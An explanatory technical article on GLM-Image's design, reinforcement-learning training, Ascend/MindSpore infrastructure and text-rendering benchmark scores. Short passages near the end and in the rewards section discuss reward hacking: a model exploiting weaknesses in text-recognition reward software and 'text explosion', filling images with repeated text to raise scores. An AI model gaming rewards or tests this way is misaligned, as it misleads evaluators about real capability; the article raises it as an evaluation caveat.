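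The gap is large, but a low loss does not guarantee good pictures. A tokenizer that gave every patch the same code would reduce the loss to zero, but its tokens would be useless.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer* (2026). They trained a tokenizer and a generator together, so that the tokenizer could make its codes easier to predict. The generator's prediction accuracy rose from 11.8 to 30.2 per cent, but the pictures got worse. Their FID, which measures how far generated pictures differ from real ones, rose from 3.82 to 8.01. The tokenizer had stopped using nearly half of its codes. When the researchers also penalised errors in the final pixels, accuracy fell back to 11.9 per cent and the FID improved to 3.32.

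This failure is unlikely in GLM-Image if Zhipu reused X-Omni's tokenizer, whose codes are frozen. But the experiment shows that tokens can be predictable without producing good pictures.

Similarly, scores per token can't be compared between language models that divide text differently, a principle that *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces to a 2019 article by Mielke. Researchers usually divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead, which works because both sets of tokens represent exactly the same text. This wouldn't settle Zhipu's comparison, since VQ-VAE and semantic tokens keep different information about a picture. Part of the lower loss may reflect detail that the semantic tokens leave out.

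Semantic tokens are designed to leave out detail, though, because the decoder supplies it. Zhipu's figures are therefore good evidence that semantic tokens gave the generator an easier task, but weak evidence that the finished pictures were better. The two loss figures also don't show how quickly each model learned, although The Decoder reports that Zhipu also credits semantic tokens with faster training. A fairer test would be to train a generator on each kind of token with the same amount of computing, give each its own decoder, and compare the pictures.

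### Larger pictures and the preview

Zhipu trained the generator in three stages, starting with small pictures because they need fewer tokens. The first stage used 256-pixel squares, which the tokenizer divides into 16-pixel patches, giving 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. The second used 512-pixel pictures, with 1,024 tokens each. The third mixed sizes from 512 to 1,024 pixels, or 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Because the decoder doubles the width and height, this last stage prepared the generator for finished pictures of 1,024 to 2,048 pixels.

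In the first stage, the generator produced tokens in raster order, row by row from the top left. When Zhipu continued this way at higher resolutions, it found it had less control over the output.

The length of the sequence probably explains much of this. During pre-training, the generator predicts each token from the real tokens before it. When it makes a new picture, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. *STAGE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for image generators, describes raster-order generation as sensitive to shifts that build up along the sequence. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling the picture, a picture of 256 tokens would go wrong 23 per cent of the time, and one of 4,096 tokens 98 per cent of the time. Real errors vary in seriousness and aren't independent, but the risk still grows with length.

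To fix this, Zhipu used the preview, making its tokens from a smaller copy of each training picture with the same proportions. The generator had learned to produce pictures of about 256 tokens in the first stage, and now had to learn to expand one into a larger picture with the same layout.

The preview tokens were too few to have much influence on training. In a picture with 4,096 full-size tokens, the 256 preview tokens account for less than 6 per cent of the average loss if every token counts equally. The generator could therefore reduce its loss more by improving textures and edges in the full grid than by improving the layout, even though a mistake in the preview can spoil everything after it. Zhipu gave the preview tokens more weight:

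L = −Σ wᵢ ln p(tᵢ | c, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) / Σ wᵢ

If each preview token had a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 1, the preview's share would rise to 20 per cent. Zhipu didn't publish the weight it used, but reported that the change improved the pictures overall.

### Learning from scores

Pre-training teaches the generator to imitate real pictures one token at a time, but doesn't directly teach it to produce a good whole picture from its own tokens. Zhipu used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for that. Researchers designed GRPO for language models and later adapted it to autoregressive image generators, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026).

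The model makes several pictures from the same prompt, and a reward system scores each one. The software then calculates each picture's advantage, which measures how far its reward Rᵢ is above or below the average of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the generator makes four versions of the tea festival poster, with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the tokens of the first two posters more likely and those of the last two less likely. The changes are largest for the best and worst posters.

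Comparing posters for the same prompt keeps the model from being rewarded just because a prompt was easy. If all four posters scored 0.9, there would be no difference to learn from, even though the scores were high. The comparison also removes the need for a second network, which some older methods train alongside the model to estimate the expected reward.

The method is crude in that it gives every token in a poster the same advantage, so a badly placed teapot in the best poster also becomes more likely. Over many groups, though, such flaws should appear at least as often in poor posters as in good ones, so this effect should fade.

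Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. The first divides each picture's probability under the new model by its probability under the model that made it. Once this ratio passes a limit for a good picture, such as 1.2, making the picture more likely brings no further benefit in that update. The second is a penalty, called the KL term, for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

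Geng and colleagues trained X-Omni with reinforcement learning for 200 steps, using 16 pictures per prompt. Their results suggest why this stage matters for a model in two halves. X-Omni's decoder had learned from the tokens of real pictures, which differed somewhat from those the generator produced. Reinforcement learning taught the generator to produce tokens that the decoder could handle well. The average reward soon exceeded the reward the team got by making several pictures with the earlier model and keeping the best.

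### Adding chance to the decoder

GRPO needs varied outputs, which the generator produces because it draws its tokens at random. A flow-matching decoder normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise to the picture. Different starting noise gives different pictures, but no step after that involves chance, so there is no practical way to calculate the step probabilities that the GRPO update requires.

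Zhipu used flow-GRPO, a version of the method for such models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, a different team from the one behind Glyph-ByT5, added a little new noise at every step. In the notation used for the decoder above, a step of length h from time t becomes

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − [v + (σ²/2t)(xₜ + (1 − t)v)]h + σ√h ε

In this formula, v is the predicted velocity, σ sets the amount of new noise and ε is a random draw. If σ is zero, the formula gives the ordinary step, xₜ − vh. The term xₜ + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise already in the mixture. In the earlier example, where xₜ = 0.2, t = 0.5 and v = −1.2, it gives the correct noise value, −0.4. The formula removes a little of this old noise to offset the new noise. In theory, the model therefore produces the same range of pictures as before, but each step is now a random draw from a bell curve with a known centre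 and width. The software can therefore calculate the probability of that step and reward or discourage it, as it would a token.

In the flow-GRPO tests, too little noise made the pictures so similar that learning slowed down, while far too much ruined them and reduced the reward to zero. The team also found that it could train with 10 steps per picture instead of the usual 40. The pictures were rougher but still good enough to compare with each other, and training went more than four times faster without reducing the final reward. Zhipu hasn't said what settings it chose for GLM-Image.

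### Which rewards went to which half?

*Refining Words in Pictures* lists three rewards for each half:

| Half | Reward | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | HPSv3, a model trained on human preferences | Visual appeal |
| Generator | Text recognition | Legibility of the writing |
| Generator | Vision-language model | Match between picture and prompt |
| Decoder | LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity | Closeness to a reference picture |
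| Decoder | Text recognition | Legibility of the writing |
| Decoder | Hand-scoring model | Anatomy of the hands |

LPIPS compares pictures using the features an image-recognition network extracts from them, which matches human judgement better than comparing individual pixels. It needs a reference picture, which a new prompt doesn't provide. At least for this reward, Zhipu therefore probably trained the decoder on tokens from real pictures and used the originals as references.

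Each half is rewarded for what it controls. Zhipu calls the generator's rewards "low-frequency", meaning they concern a picture's large features, and the decoder's "high-frequency", meaning they concern fine detail. The decoder never receives the prompt, so scoring it on following instructions would make little sense. The tokens may be too coarse for the generator to do much about a badly drawn finger. A single score for both halves would sometimes penalise one for the other's mistake. Text in a picture depends on both halves, so it makes sense that both have a text-recognition reward.

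Training both halves at once can also make learning unstable. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MAR-GRPO*, tried this with another kind of hybrid, in which a small diffusion network works alongside the autoregressive part at every step. The images' human-preference scores began to fall after about 250 rounds of training, but improved steadily when the researchers froze the diffusion network. They blamed noisy gradients passing through the diffusion network, and the fact that this network kept changing while the autoregressive part was learning to work with it. The gradient problem wouldn't arise in the same way in GLM-Image, because its autoregressive generator gives an explicit probability for each token, but the problem of a changing diffusion network could.

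Separate training doesn't entirely remove that second problem. If Zhipu tuned the generator first and then changed the decoder, the generator would have learned to work with an older version of the decoder. Zhipu hasn't disclosed the order, or how much weight it gave each reward in the total.

The text-recognition reward affects how to read GLM-Image's text scores. Zhipu hasn't published its formula, but Liu and colleagues used a simple one for flow-GRPO:

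R = max(1 − Nₑ/N, 0)

N is the number of characters requested, and Nₑ is the number of single-character changes needed to correct what the software read. A tea festival poster with one wrong character out of eleven would score 0.91.

The team measured success with the same formula. On new prompts of the type used in training, text accuracy in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, rose from 59 to 92 per cent with the KL penalty, while a separate measure of image quality barely changed, from 4.07 to 4.06. Without the penalty, text accuracy was slightly higher, at 93 per cent, but image quality fell to 3.66.

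Text benchmarks for image models commonly rely on recognition software too. Training against such software should make generated text easier to read, but it can also teach a model to exploit the software's weaknesses. A recogniser might identify 节 from its context even if a stroke is missing, and give the malformed character full marks. Geng and colleagues scored X-Omni's text with two recognition systems, which makes the weaknesses of either one harder to exploit. Zhipu hasn't named the software behind its text reward, so outsiders can't tell how closely it resembles the software in the benchmarks. Human readers could check the text independently.

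## What did it take to train on Ascend servers with MindSpore?

Zhipu trained at least the generator on Atlas 800T A2 servers. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's student supercomputing team (上海交大超算队) wrote a guide to running a DeepSeek model on two of these servers. The team installed Huawei's driver for the Ascend 910B and counted eight chips per server, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's product page, *Atlas 800T A2 Training Server*, doesn't name the chip.

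The press report that named the 910C is almost certainly wrong, because Lockwood's notes on the Ascend family list that chip under the next generation of servers, the A3.

Huawei makes at least four grades of 910B, according to a comparison by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The slowest has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so the Atlas server must use one of the other three. Their peak speeds are about 313, 376 and 400 teraflops, or trillion arithmetic operations a second, on the 16-bit numbers common in training. TechInsights reports that the previous Atlas 800 training server had four Kunpeng processors, and the A2 probably has four too.

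The table compares the server with a standard Nvidia machine containing eight H100s. The H100's memory, link and network speeds are Nvidia's published figures.

| | Atlas 800T A2 | Eight-H100 server |
|---|---|---|
| Total accelerator memory | 512 GB | 640 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 1.6 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip | 313–400 teraflops | 989 teraflops |
| Peak 16-bit speed per server | 2,500–3,200 teraflops | 7,900 teraflops |
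| Links inside the server, per chip | about 392 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Network between servers, per chip | 200 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |

On paper, it takes roughly two and a half to three Atlas servers to match one Nvidia server. The 910B is closer to Nvidia's older A100, which peaks at 312 teraflops. Memory is less of a problem. Training GLM-Image's generator takes 144 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of more than two Huawei chips but less than a third of a server's.

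Huawei's later servers have improved less in 16-bit speed than in their headline figures. The Atlas 650E, with eight Ascend 950DT chips, reaches 3,400 teraflops on 16-bit numbers, according to Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* page. It improved more in memory bandwidth and in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

### Links between the chips

The chips in each server exchange data over a Huawei bus called HCCS. In older Atlas servers, HCCS connected the chips in two groups of four, and a job using four chips or fewer failed if its chips came from both groups. Huawei's *Atlas training product* manual excludes the 800T A2 from the scheduling that handles this restriction. This is consistent with the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), which describes using another A2-generation system where HCCS connects the eight chips in each server.

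The speed of these links is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from a third-party specification sheet, EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, which also lists more cores for the chip than CSET found. A Huawei team, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), instead wrote in *MindVL* that the 910B relies on ordinary PCIe connections at 64 gigabytes a second. That is hard to reconcile with the TeleChat description, unless the team meant a different server.

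Data travels between servers over RoCE, a form of Ethernet that lets one machine read and write another's memory without involving the main processors. Each chip can send 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second this way, far less than it can exchange with other chips in the same server.

The software has to organise communication around the slowest connection, which here is the network between servers. Suppose Zhipu trained several copies of the generator on different data and had to combine their gradients, each 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the eight chips in a server add up their gradients first, each chip then handles an eighth of the total, or 2.25 gigabytes. In a common method, it sends about twice that amount over the network, which takes 0.18 seconds. Without the first step, each chip would send about 36 gigabytes, which would take 1.4 seconds.

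### Matrix and vector units

A 910B has 20 to 25 active cores. Each core contains one cube unit, which multiplies small matrices, and two vector units, which do simpler operations on lists of numbers, such as adding or rescaling them. Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so the cube unit provides most of the speed.

CSET calculates a chip's peak speed as

8,704 operations per cycle × number of cores × cycles per second

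Each core can do 8,704 operations per cycle, so 24 cores running at 1.8 billion cycles a second give the 376 teraflops of the chip's middle grade. The cube unit accounts for 8,192 of those operations, because it multiplies two 16 by 16 matrices per cycle, which takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions. The two vector units do the other 512. When training needs only vector operations, the chip can therefore reach at most 6 per cent of its advertised speed. Huawei's first Ascend 910 had only one vector unit per core, and CSET thinks Huawei added the second because the cube unit had to wait.

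The 910C puts two such chips in one package. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, reports that each chip has 24 cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, with the same mix of units in every core.

Before a core can calculate on data in the chip's main memory, a transfer engine has to copy a piece of it into a small buffer beside the vector units. The engine copies the result back afterwards. Programmers using Ascend C, Huawei's language for the chips, have to split the data into tiles that fit the buffer, schedule the copying so that the next tile arrives while the core works on the current one, and add signals to keep the stages in order. *AgenticCANN* (2026) contrasts this with Nvidia's system, in which programmers write code for many small threads and the hardware switches between them. However, the fastest Nvidia code also involves careful tiling by hand.

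Mistakes in this work are often hard to see. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) deals with Ascend programs that compile and run but produce wrong numbers, for example because they mishandle the edge of a tile or add up 16-bit values incorrectly. In training, such an error might show up only as a model that learns slightly worse than it should.

### CANN and MindSpore

Most model developers never write Ascend C because CANN, Huawei's software layer for the chips, includes a library of ready-made operators. An operator is a single operation on a block of numbers, such as multiplying two matrices. CANN also contains a compiler, a runtime that starts work on the chip, and HCCL, a library for exchanging data between chips. Nvidia's equivalents include cuDNN for operators and NCCL for communication.

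MindSpore runs on top of CANN. It works out how to calculate the gradient, divides the work among the chips, and turns a developer's Python code into operators in one of two modes. Static-graph mode compiles the whole network before running it, which gives MindSpore more chances to remove unnecessary work. Dynamic-graph mode issues operators one by one as the Python program runs. This makes the program easier to change and debug, and suits data of varying sizes, such as the mixed picture sizes in the last stage of the generator's pre-training.

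The MindSpore team's announcement refers to dynamic graphs, which require a server's processors to supply operators continuously. The processors in Zhipu's servers couldn't always keep up.

### Issuing operators in a pipeline

Before the chip can run an operator in dynamic mode, the host processor has to execute the line of Python, work out the shape of the result so that it can reserve memory, and dispatch the operator to the chip. If a single thread does all three stages, it can't start preparing the next operator until it has dispatched the current one.

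Suppose the stages take 4, 3 and 3 microseconds, and the chip needs 6 microseconds to run each operator. The host then delivers one operator every 10 microseconds, so the chip is idle for 4 microseconds out of every 10, or 40 per cent of the time.

Huawei's engineers turned the stages into a pipeline with overlapping work, like stations on an assembly line. In the invented example, the times in microseconds become:

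| Operator | Python | Shape | Dispatch | On the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–4 | 4–7 | 7–10 | 10–16 |
| B | 4–8 | 8–11 | 11–14 | 16–22 |
| C | 8–12 | 12–15 | 15–18 | 22–28 |

Each operator still takes 10 microseconds to prepare, but a new one is ready every 4 microseconds because the slowest stage takes that long. After the first operator, the chip always has work waiting.

In this example, the chip gets through operators 67 per cent faster. The MindSpore team reports a 20 per cent speedup in actual training. A smaller gain makes sense because many real operators take much longer than 6 microseconds. Multiplying the vectors of 8,192 tokens by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 1,400 microseconds at 200 teraflops. In that time, even the unimproved host can prepare about 140 more operators, so the chip waits mainly during long runs of small operators. A 20 per cent speedup means that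 each step took a sixth less time, so the chips had probably spent at least a sixth of their time waiting.

The problem also occurs outside MindSpore. Chen and colleagues at Huawei had described a similar pipeline for MindVL, which they trained with software built on Megatron, a PyTorch-based system. *Get Started with Ascend NPU*, the manual for another training program called VeOmni, recommends tying threads to particular processor cores, partly to reduce the time spent scheduling tasks.

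### Communicating during computation

A stream is a queue of work for the chip. Operators in one stream run one after another, so if computation and communication share a stream, the arithmetic units and the network each sit idle while the other is in use.

Much of this waiting is unnecessary. Training calculates gradients from the network's last layer back to its first, so the chips can start combining the last layer's gradient while they calculate the second-to-last layer's. Huawei's engineers gave communication and computation separate streams to make this possible. Different groups of communicating chips could also have their own streams, so that one group's traffic didn't delay another's.

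The two kinds of stream share one pool of memory. With separate pools, memory freed by one stream would be unavailable to the other, a serious waste on a 64-gigabyte chip. When they share memory, the software must prevent a calculation from overwriting a gradient that is still being sent.

The team says the change made training 10 per cent faster. If a step took 4 seconds of computation and 0.4 seconds of communication, hiding all the communication would produce that gain. Hiding communication can't make a step shorter than its computation time.

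### Merging operators

Separate operators usually write their results to main memory, and the next operator has to read them back. A fused operator does several jobs while the data is in the small buffers, which saves transfers and leaves the host fewer operators to dispatch. The MindSpore team names two fused operators from CANN's library.

One is the AdamW EMA routine. For each parameter θ with gradient g, AdamW keeps an average m of recent gradients and an average v of their squares:

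m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η[m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λθ]

Here η is the step size, the hats mark a correction for the early steps, ε prevents division by zero, and λ pulls parameters gently towards zero. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. The fused operator then also updates an averaged copy of the parameter:

θ̄ ← γθ̄ + (1 − γ)θ

If γ is 0.999, the copy reflects roughly the last thousand steps. A diffusion model's parameters tend to fluctuate late in training because each step uses different images, noise and times. Averaging cancels much of this fluctuation.

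The MindSpore team credits the operator with steadier training, but the steadiness comes from this averaging, which developers also use on Nvidia chips. Fusion saves time and shouldn't change the result apart from rounding. The saving from adding the average to an existing AdamW operator is modest. The two jobs read or write ten numbers per parameter when run separately and nine when combined, because the new value of θ is already in the buffer. The team doesn't report a speed gain for this operator.

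The other fused operator, COC, is for tensor parallelism, in which several chips share a single matrix multiplication. If each chip holds only a slice of the input, the chips must first collect the missing slices from each other, an operation called AllGather. If each chip produces a partial result, the chips then add the results together and divide the sum among themselves, which is called ReduceScatter.

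The next calculation usually needs the result of the exchange, so separate streams don't help much here. COC divides the matrix multiplication into blocks, which lets the chip send the result of one block while it calculates the next. Only the first or last transfer doesn't overlap with a calculation.

The team reports that COC improved communication efficiency by 15 per cent. The effect on training time depends on how much of each step this kind of communication takes up. If it took up a fifth, making it 15 per cent faster would shorten the step by less than 3 per cent.

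### What the percentages leave out

The gains would be easier to judge alongside the model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into training the model. For a network like the generator it is approximately

MFU = 6NT / P

where N is the number of parameters, T the tokens each chip processes per second and P its peak speed. Suppose a 376-teraflop chip processed 1,000 tokens a second before the pipeline and 1,200 after. Its utilisation would rise from 14 to 17 per cent, which is poor. A rise from 2,500 tokens to 3,000 would take it from 36 to 43 per cent, a respectable figure for a large run. Both are gains of 20 per cent.

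The MindSpore team doesn't give the utilisation, the size of the cluster or a comparison with Nvidia. The cluster's size matters because communication usually takes up a larger share of each step as a cluster grows, so a 10 per cent gain on 64 chips might be quite different on 1,000. Some of the improvement may also be MindSpore catching up with PyTorch, which has for years overlapped gradient exchange with computation on Nvidia chips.

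### Moving a model from Nvidia's software

The best recent measurement of the gap comes from *TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a Shenzhen team separate from the one behind MindVL. The team moved PyTorch training programs from H100s to Ascend 910Cs, including one from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. That program took 128 seconds on eight H100s and 563 seconds on eight 910Cs, or 4.4 times as long. By the researchers' estimate, the 910C has about 76 per cent of the H100's peak speed. That difference alone would account for only about 40 of the 435 extra seconds.

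Nvidia's advantage came largely from compilation. With PyTorch's compilation turned off, the H100s took 338 seconds, so compilation made them 2.6 times faster. The 910Cs, which ran without compilation, were 1.7 times slower than the uncompiled H100s. The researchers couldn't get Ascend's compiler to produce a working version of the whole program, so one operation, which shifted some data by a single token, still ran as a series of separate copies and took 2.6 milliseconds. Rewriting the operation for Ascend cut that to 0.5 milliseconds.

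The team then had an AI coding agent study what Nvidia's compiler had changed and look for equivalent improvements on Ascend. Within 12 hours, the agent had cut the contest program's time to an average of 283 seconds over three attempts. On four other training programs, including image classification and a vision-language model, the 910C's average time fell from 2.8 to 1.5 times the H100's, close to the 1.3 that the difference in peak speed would predict.

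The contest program was a severe test, since competitors had spent months tuning it for H100s. The results also don't measure Zhipu's system, which used MindSpore and the older 910B. But they suggest that a straightforward port wastes much of an Ascend chip's speed, and that engineers can recover a good part of the lost speed. Zhipu had help from Huawei's engineers.

MindVL, a paper by Chen and colleagues at Huawei, reports that CANN lacks some less common operators and that simple adaptations of Nvidia-based software are costly and slow. Convolutions, a standard operation in image networks, ran so inefficiently in CANN 8.0 that the team replaced them with equivalent matrix multiplications. To check that the new software calculated correctly, the team gave hundreds of identical inputs to the new and original programs and found average differences within 0.005. It then compared the progress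 of training runs, and finally the trained models, whose scores on general benchmarks were within 1.5 points of each other.

Zhipu would have needed similar checks when it loaded GLM-4-9B-0414 into MindSpore, particularly if it had trained that model with PyTorch. A small error in one layer could have damaged abilities the language model already had.

Less common combinations of features can cause more trouble. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports that running two large models on 16 Ascend chips required twelve changes to Huawei's version of vLLM. Several of the faults appeared only when Yu divided a multimodal model's layers between groups of chips, an arrangement the developers seemed not to have tested. Hardware-level errors also occasionally stopped the program under sustained load. Yu was running finished models, and such errors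 would be more disruptive in training. After the repairs, the system gave correct results, with benchmark scores that matched or exceeded the reference.

### How widely do developers use MindSpore?

Nobody seems to publish a reliable figure for MindSpore's share of training on Ascend, but Huawei has also put much of its effort into supporting PyTorch. An add-on called torch_npu translates PyTorch's operators into CANN's, and both the TrainBridge team and Yu used it. Many of Huawei Cloud's guides to training open language models on Ascend are for PyTorch, and Huawei's MindVL team chose a PyTorch-based system.

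PyTorch is the easier choice for most developers because they can keep much of their existing code. MindSpore gives Huawei control over the whole path from Python to the chip, so its engineers can change how the framework issues operators without waiting for an outside project. That control was useful in a joint effort like GLM-Image, but a team without Huawei's help would have to weigh it against rewriting its training code and finding engineers who know the framework. Zhipu returned to PyTorch for the code it published with Hugging Face for running GLM-Image, so most people who download the model never need MindSpore.

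## How accurately does it write text inside images?

GLM-Image got its best results on CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench, two tests of how accurately a model writes text in images. In both, the model generates images from a fixed set of prompts, then software reads the text in the images and compares it with the text in the prompts.

### CVTG-2K: several short texts in one picture

*Investigating Text Insulation and Attention Mechanisms for Complex Visual Text Generation* (Tai, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced CVTG-2K, a set of 2,000 English prompts written by OpenAI's o1-mini. Each prompt describes a scene with two to five separate pieces of text, called regions, such as a shop sign, a billboard and a bus stop on the same street. Half the prompts also specify the size, colour or font of the text. Several short texts can be harder to produce than one because a model may mix them up, leave one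 out or add extra words.

A program called PPOCR-v4 lists the words it can read in each picture. Word accuracy is the share of requested words that appear on this list with exactly the right spelling:

word accuracy = requested words found / requested words

The second measure, normalised edit distance (NED), gives partial credit. For each requested word w, the software finds the most similar word r on the list and calculates

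1 − d(w, r) / max(|w|, |r|)

Here d is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one word into the other, and |w| and |r| are the lengths of the words. NED is the average over all requested words. A higher NED is better, despite the name.

Suppose an English version of the tea festival poster should read "Spring Tea Festival", but the model writes "Spring Tea Festval". Two of the three words are right, so word accuracy is 0.667. The misspelt word is missing one of its eight letters, so it scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The NED is (1 + 1 + 0.875)/3 = 0.958.

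Neither measure depends on where the words appear or what colour they are. "Festival" would count even if it appeared on the teapot instead of in the title. Extra gibberish doesn't lower word accuracy if the requested words are also there.

### LongText-Bench: whole passages

Geng and colleagues at Tencent created LongText-Bench because existing tests used short texts. It has 160 prompts in English and 160 in Chinese, covering eight kinds of material, including signs, slides, web pages and dialogue. GPT-4o drafted the prompts, and the researchers reviewed them and adjusted their length. Most of the English texts have 10 to 50 words, and the longer Chinese ones usually have more than 60 characters.

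The model makes four pictures for each prompt, which reduces the effect of chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, then reads the text in them. Qwen doesn't reliably return separate passages in the right order, so an edit distance could penalise a picture whose text is perfect. The researchers used a text accuracy score instead.

### Was it first among open models?

In January 2026 Zhipu reported that GLM-Image had an average word accuracy of 0.9116 on CVTG-2K, a benchmark for writing text in several regions of an image. Seedream 4.5, a closed model from ByteDance, scored 0.899, and Alibaba's open Qwen-Image-2512 scored 0.8604. Seedream did slightly better than GLM-Image on prompts with five regions of text, scoring 0.9008 to GLM-Image's 0.8975.

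These are good scores, but a user would often need more than one attempt. The prompts ask for about eight words on average. If each word had an independent 91 per cent chance of being right, fewer than half the pictures would have no mistakes. The true share of pictures without mistakes is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster in the same pictures.

Many of the mistakes were also worse than a missing letter. Tai and colleagues report an NED of 0.9557 for GLM-Image. Correct words score 1, so the other 9 per cent must average only about 0.5. Some were probably near misses, while others were unrecognisable or absent.

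Zhipu reported that GLM-Image scored 0.9788 in Chinese and 0.9524 in English on LongText-Bench. Seedream 4.5 scored higher in both languages. Qwen-Image-2512, GLM-Image's closest open rival, scored slightly higher in English, at 0.9561. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) gives Qwen-Image-2512's Chinese score as 0.965, which puts GLM-Image ahead in Chinese and on the average of the two languages. If the score is a share of words, the English gap between GLM-Image and Qwen-Image-2512 is about 16 words in 4,300.

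GLM-Image clearly beat Qwen-Image-2512 on CVTG-2K, but Tai and colleagues also list Emu3.5, an open model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence described in 2025. Emu3.5 scored 0.9123 on word accuracy and 0.9656 on NED, both higher than GLM-Image's scores. Their word accuracy differs by about 11 words in 16,000, so the two models effectively tied. Zhipu's claim that GLM-Image ranks first among open models is fair if "first" means in the top group, but the scores don't show a clear winner.

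### Results from other teams

Later papers often copy Zhipu's scores. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), for example, gives the same two English figures in a comparison from November. Copying doesn't confirm the scores, but two other teams appear to have tested GLM-Image themselves.

Tai and colleagues made a harder test, CVTG-Hard. Its 400 prompts are the most difficult ones from CVTG-2K and their Chinese translations. Chinese has no spaces between words, so they counted a requested phrase as correct only if text-recognition software read the whole phrase correctly, even if it ran over several lines. They left out Emu3.5 because it was too slow to run on their equipment.

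| Model | English, words correct | Chinese, phrases correct |
|---|---|---|
| TextCrafter | 0.8862 | 0.8692 |
| GLM-Image | 0.8171 | 0.8610 |
| LongCat-Image | 0.7991 | 0.6894 |
| Z-Image | 0.7218 | 0.7125 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.6719 | 0.5821 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.6312 | 0.6526 |

TextCrafter is the researchers' own system, a version of Qwen-Image with extra training for text. GLM-Image beat all the other models, and its lead was much larger in Chinese than in English. This is the best outside evidence for Zhipu's claim, although the table includes the original Qwen-Image rather than the newer 2512 version.

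*WeLM-Image* (2026), a paper from Tencent's WeChat team, reports less favourable results than Zhipu's. GLM-Image scored 0.912 in English and 0.972 in Chinese on LongText-Bench, and 0.886 on CVTG-2K. The Chinese score is close to Zhipu's, but the English score is 0.04 lower and the CVTG-2K score about 0.026 lower. Several other models' scores also differ from those their developers published, which suggests that the WeChat team ran the models itself.

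GLM-Image averaged 0.942 on LongText-Bench in that comparison. Six other open entries scored higher, though some were versions of the same model. One of the six was Qwen-Image-2512, at 0.954, which had ranked below GLM-Image in Zhipu's average. The WeChat team's own model scored 0.931, below GLM-Image, so there is little reason to suspect that the team chose settings to favor its own model over GLM-Image.

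The settings may still explain some of the difference. Zhipu advises expanding prompts with a language model first, and the WeChat team may not have done this. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* reports that prompt expansion raised the English score of another open model, ERNIE-Image, from 0.968 to 0.980. A gain of that size would account for about a third of GLM-Image's English gap.

Overall, the evidence for GLM-Image's Chinese writing is stronger than for its English.

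### Which part of the design deserves the credit?

Zhipu hasn't published tests that remove one component at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes to text accuracy. The Glyph Encoder probably helps, since it gives the decoder the exact spelling of the text. The generator started as a language model, which may help with long passages, and Zhipu trained both the generator and the decoder with a reward for legible text. Zhipu may also have trained on more images containing text than its rivals did.

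Tencent's X-Omni is a rough comparison. It has a similar generator and tokenizer, and Geng and colleagues also rewarded it for legible text, but it has no Glyph Encoder. X-Omni scored 0.900 in English and 0.814 in Chinese on LongText-Bench, so GLM-Image's advantage is about three times as large in Chinese as in English, as one would expect if the Glyph Encoder helped most with complicated characters.

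X-Omni may instead have been weaker in Chinese because its decoder started with almost no ability to draw the characters. The decoder is built from FLUX.1-dev, which scored 0.607 in English on the same test but just 0.005 in Chinese. The original Qwen-Image scored 0.946 in Chinese without a Glyph Encoder, so such a component isn't essential.

The evidence for the reward is better. To make TextCrafter, Tai and colleagues trained Qwen-Image by reinforcement learning on four Nvidia A100 chips, first for general quality and then for legible text. Its word accuracy on the English half of CVTG-Hard rose from 0.6312 to 0.8792, above GLM-Image's 0.8171, with no change to the model's architecture. A separate method, which directed the model's attention to the right area for each piece of text, alone raised the score only to 0.7422. The reward could therefore explain a large part of GLM-Image's result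 too, though Qwen-Image may have had more room to improve.

Because the weights are public, an engineer could easily run a partial ablation by repeating both tests with the Glyph Encoder's input left empty and comparing the scores. The prompts in both tests put the requested text in quotation marks, which GLM-Image's software needs to pass the spelling to the decoder. The comparison would show how much the finished model depends on the encoder, but not how well a model trained without one could perform.

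### When software sets the reward and the test

Because Zhipu used text recognition as a reward, GLM-Image's scores may partly reflect weaknesses that the reward software shares with the software that reads the test images. In the TextCrafter experiment, Tai and colleagues used software from the PaddleOCR family for the reward, and PPOCR-v4, which scores CVTG-2K, belongs to the same family. But TextCrafter also did very well on LongText-Bench, which uses Alibaba's vision-language model to read the images, so its improvement can't come only from exploiting quirks in PaddleOCR. The same argument applies to GLM-Image, which scored well on both tests.

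A reward can also lead a model to fill a picture with repeated text, because this makes the requested words more likely to appear somewhere. Tai and colleagues call this "text explosion", and they reduced the reward when a picture contained more than 1.5 times the requested amount of text. CVTG-2K's word accuracy wouldn't detect this, because it counts only the requested words. Zhipu hasn't said whether its reward includes a similar penalty.

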